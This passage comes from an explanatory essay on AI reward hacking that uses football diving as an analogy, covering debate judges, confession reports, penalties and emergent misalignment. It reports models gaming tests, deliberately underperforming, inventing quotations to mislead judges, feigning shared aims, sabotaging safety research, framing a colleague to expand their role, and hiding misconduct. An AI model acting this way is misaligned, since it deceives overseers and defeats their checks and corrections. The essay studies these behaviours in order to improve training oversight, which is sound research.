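But critics can deceive the judge too. In early trials, the judge favoured long criticism, so the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. In Kenton and colleagues' tests with a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, much as a player dives to win a foul. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

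The benefit also depends on what the critic knows and how the judge uses it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles, without any training. In each pair, a weaker model judged a stronger one's answers. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, cutting the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and leaving false negatives roughly unchanged.

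In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. A referee would likewise learn little from a defender who saw no more of the fall than he did. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

People may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that collected 507 human judgements on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half the participants began with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

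The improvement is encouraging, but participants chose between two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. Even after the debate, more than two in five judgements were wrong. Weighted combinations of several people's votes did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. These results are less favourable to debate than the mathematics result, perhaps because a judge can check a step in a proof but must take a claim about an unfamiliar technology largely on trust.

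### Rewarding admissions

A footballer who admits to a dive may lose the penalty and get a yellow card, so he has little reason to confess. OpenAI has tried to remove this disincentive for models. After completing a task, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions, and a judge rewards the report only for honesty. The model keeps its reward for the task even if it admits to cheating. A league could not copy this, because letting a confessed diver keep the penalty would be unfair to the other team.

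Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that the method can work with a judge that makes mistakes. Honesty earns more on average as long as

chance that the judge accepts a true admission > chance that it accepts a false denial

If a false denial works half the time, an admission has to succeed only slightly more often. Judging an admission should be easier than judging the original task, because the judge only needs to verify one specific fault that the model has pointed out, instead of searching for faults and possibly missing some.

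OpenAI tested this on writing tasks that set a word count for each sentence. It used the same weak judge, which was bad at counting, to grade both the writing and the reports. The model learned to label its sentences with the required word counts, whether or not the counts were correct, and the judge got worse at noticing failures. Yet the reports became more accurate throughout training, eventually reaching close to 100 per cent.

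Some faults are harder to admit than a miscounted sentence. The model was more likely to leave a failure out of its report if it had misunderstood the task, because it had not detected the error. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a consequence of scoring well. Barak and colleagues also note that reports may miss problems nobody thought to ask about, and that they reveal misconduct without preventing it.

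The method depends on developers not lowering the reward for a task because of what the model admits. If they did, the model, like the footballer, would have a reason not to admit it. Developers can still use the reports to find and repair faulty tasks.

### Penalising what the evaluator catches

Penalties in training have one clear advantage over the FA's bans, because the evaluator can also withhold the undeserved reward and leave a model caught cheating with no gain.

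Detection still has to be frequent enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.6, while a cheat earns 1 if the evaluator misses it and −*S* if the evaluator catches it. At a detection rate of 10 per cent, cheating pays less than honesty only if

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × *S* < 0.6

so *S* must be more than 3. If the evaluator also wrongly punishes 2 per cent of honest attempts, the penalty has to be more than 3.9, because false accusations make honesty less rewarding too. The same problem arises when referees book players who were really fouled.

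A penalty works best when the offence is easy to measure. Kenton and colleagues deducted reward from critics in proportion to how far they exceeded the word limit, and this kept the length of their critiques under control. A program can count words with certainty, but it usually cannot recognise a misleading argument as reliably.

Evidence about penalties for more serious misconduct is harder to interpret. OpenAI compared o3 at the end of its capability training with the released version, which had also been trained to improve its conduct. In a test that pressed the model to falsify records, misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent of cases. In another, where a high score would have stopped the model's deployment, misconduct rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. These figures reflect everything OpenAI did between the two versions, so they do not isolate the effect of penalties. Penalties can also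 teach a model to hide misconduct instead of stopping it.

If developers can identify the flaw that made cheating worthwhile, fixing that flaw is therefore safer than penalising the cheating they happen to catch. The NBA took a similar approach when it told officials to stop rewarding non-basketball moves with foul calls.

### Whether learned cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Anthropic gave models information about ways to cheat and then trained them on its own programming tasks, where the cheats worked. The models learned to cheat and also behaved badly in unrelated tests, where they pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from one kind of bad behavior to others emergent misalignment.

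*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the study at AISI with publicly available models. The models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but the cheating spread unevenly to other misconduct. The table shows four training runs in which the models had learned about the cheats from invented documents. In the last test, a model working as a trading assistant could frame a human colleague for misconduct to expand its own role.

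| Model and run | Average misconduct across six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

In the first run, this one test accounts for about five-sixths of the total, and the average across the other five is 2.4 per cent. Versions of the smaller model trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled also became somewhat worse, so cheating may not explain all of its misconduct. In another part of the study, a larger OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, learned to cheat and scored better on the conduct tests afterwards.

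In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer link between learning to cheat and misconduct in other settings. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would normally fail. Misconduct elsewhere rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

Their experiments also suggest that how far cheating spreads to other conduct depends on how the model interprets it. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but otherwise behaved much like models that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from similar instructions, so their effect may depend on the model or the training.

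Jose and Stastny then tried to instil the same attitude before the model learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as useful to developers. Its answers then favoured cheating, even when they were challenged. But after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, against 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated values can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will affect it.

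There is firmer evidence that cheating on one kind of task leads to cheating on others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that learned cheating carried over to unfamiliar kinds of task, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar results from other experiments. Broader misconduct appears in only some models, for reasons that are still unclear.

Football offers only a partial comparison. Trestcov found that players from leagues with VAR fouled less in European matches without it, so their restraint carried over from one match to another. But nobody seems to have measured whether diving makes footballers less honest in the rest of their lives. *Predicting Deviant Behaviors in Sports Using the Extended Theory of Planned Behavior* describes athletes who justify conduct in competition that would cause problems in everyday life. *Linking Sport Participation With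 Prosocial and Antisocial Behaviours in Adolescents* reports mixed findings on whether young people who play sport behave better or worse.

If athletes do keep cheating in sport separate from how they behave elsewhere, they resemble the model that cheated with permission and otherwise behaved normally. A footballer might see diving as part of the game without thinking it acceptable to lie at home. But he knows when the match has ended, while a model may have no equally clear sign that a task is over and ordinary standards apply.

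Training a model to behave well in one area can improve its behavior in others too. Liang and colleagues trained their chatbot only on shopping conversations, yet its average score on general tests of whether it avoids making things up rose from 0.44 to 0.50. The version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which training a model to admit factual mistakes also made it more likely to admit hidden aims.

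### Whether better evaluators are enough

The argument for relying on better evaluators is that a model learns deception from training only if it is rewarded by mistake. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, misconduct did not increase in the runs without cheating. The correct-reward run by Wen and colleagues and the full-passage rerun by Chandna and colleagues also support this argument. Hindsight and debate both give the evaluator better information, and they reduced misleading behaviour without any attempt to improve the model's values.

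Those who doubt that this is enough point out that a model can learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards. Højmark and colleagues cite a program trained on a game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The evaluator made no mistake, but both aims earned the same reward during training. A model trained by a perfect evaluator might similarly learn to please evaluators, and then behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading it.

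OpenAI's study of o3 gives this worry some support. During part of training, the model reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded, even though successful reward hacking remained very rare. This suggests that such reasoning can increase without frequent undeserved rewards. But reasoning about a grader is not misconduct, and the study did not test a model whose evaluator had never made a mistake.

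More accurate rewards should prevent most of the deception that training teaches directly, and improving them is the obvious place to start. But the doubters have the stronger argument about situations where nobody checks a model's work, because better rewards cannot guarantee how it will behave there. Sport provides little evidence on this because professional matches always have a referee. Developers would have to test this behavior separately, in situations where the model has no reason to expect a grader.
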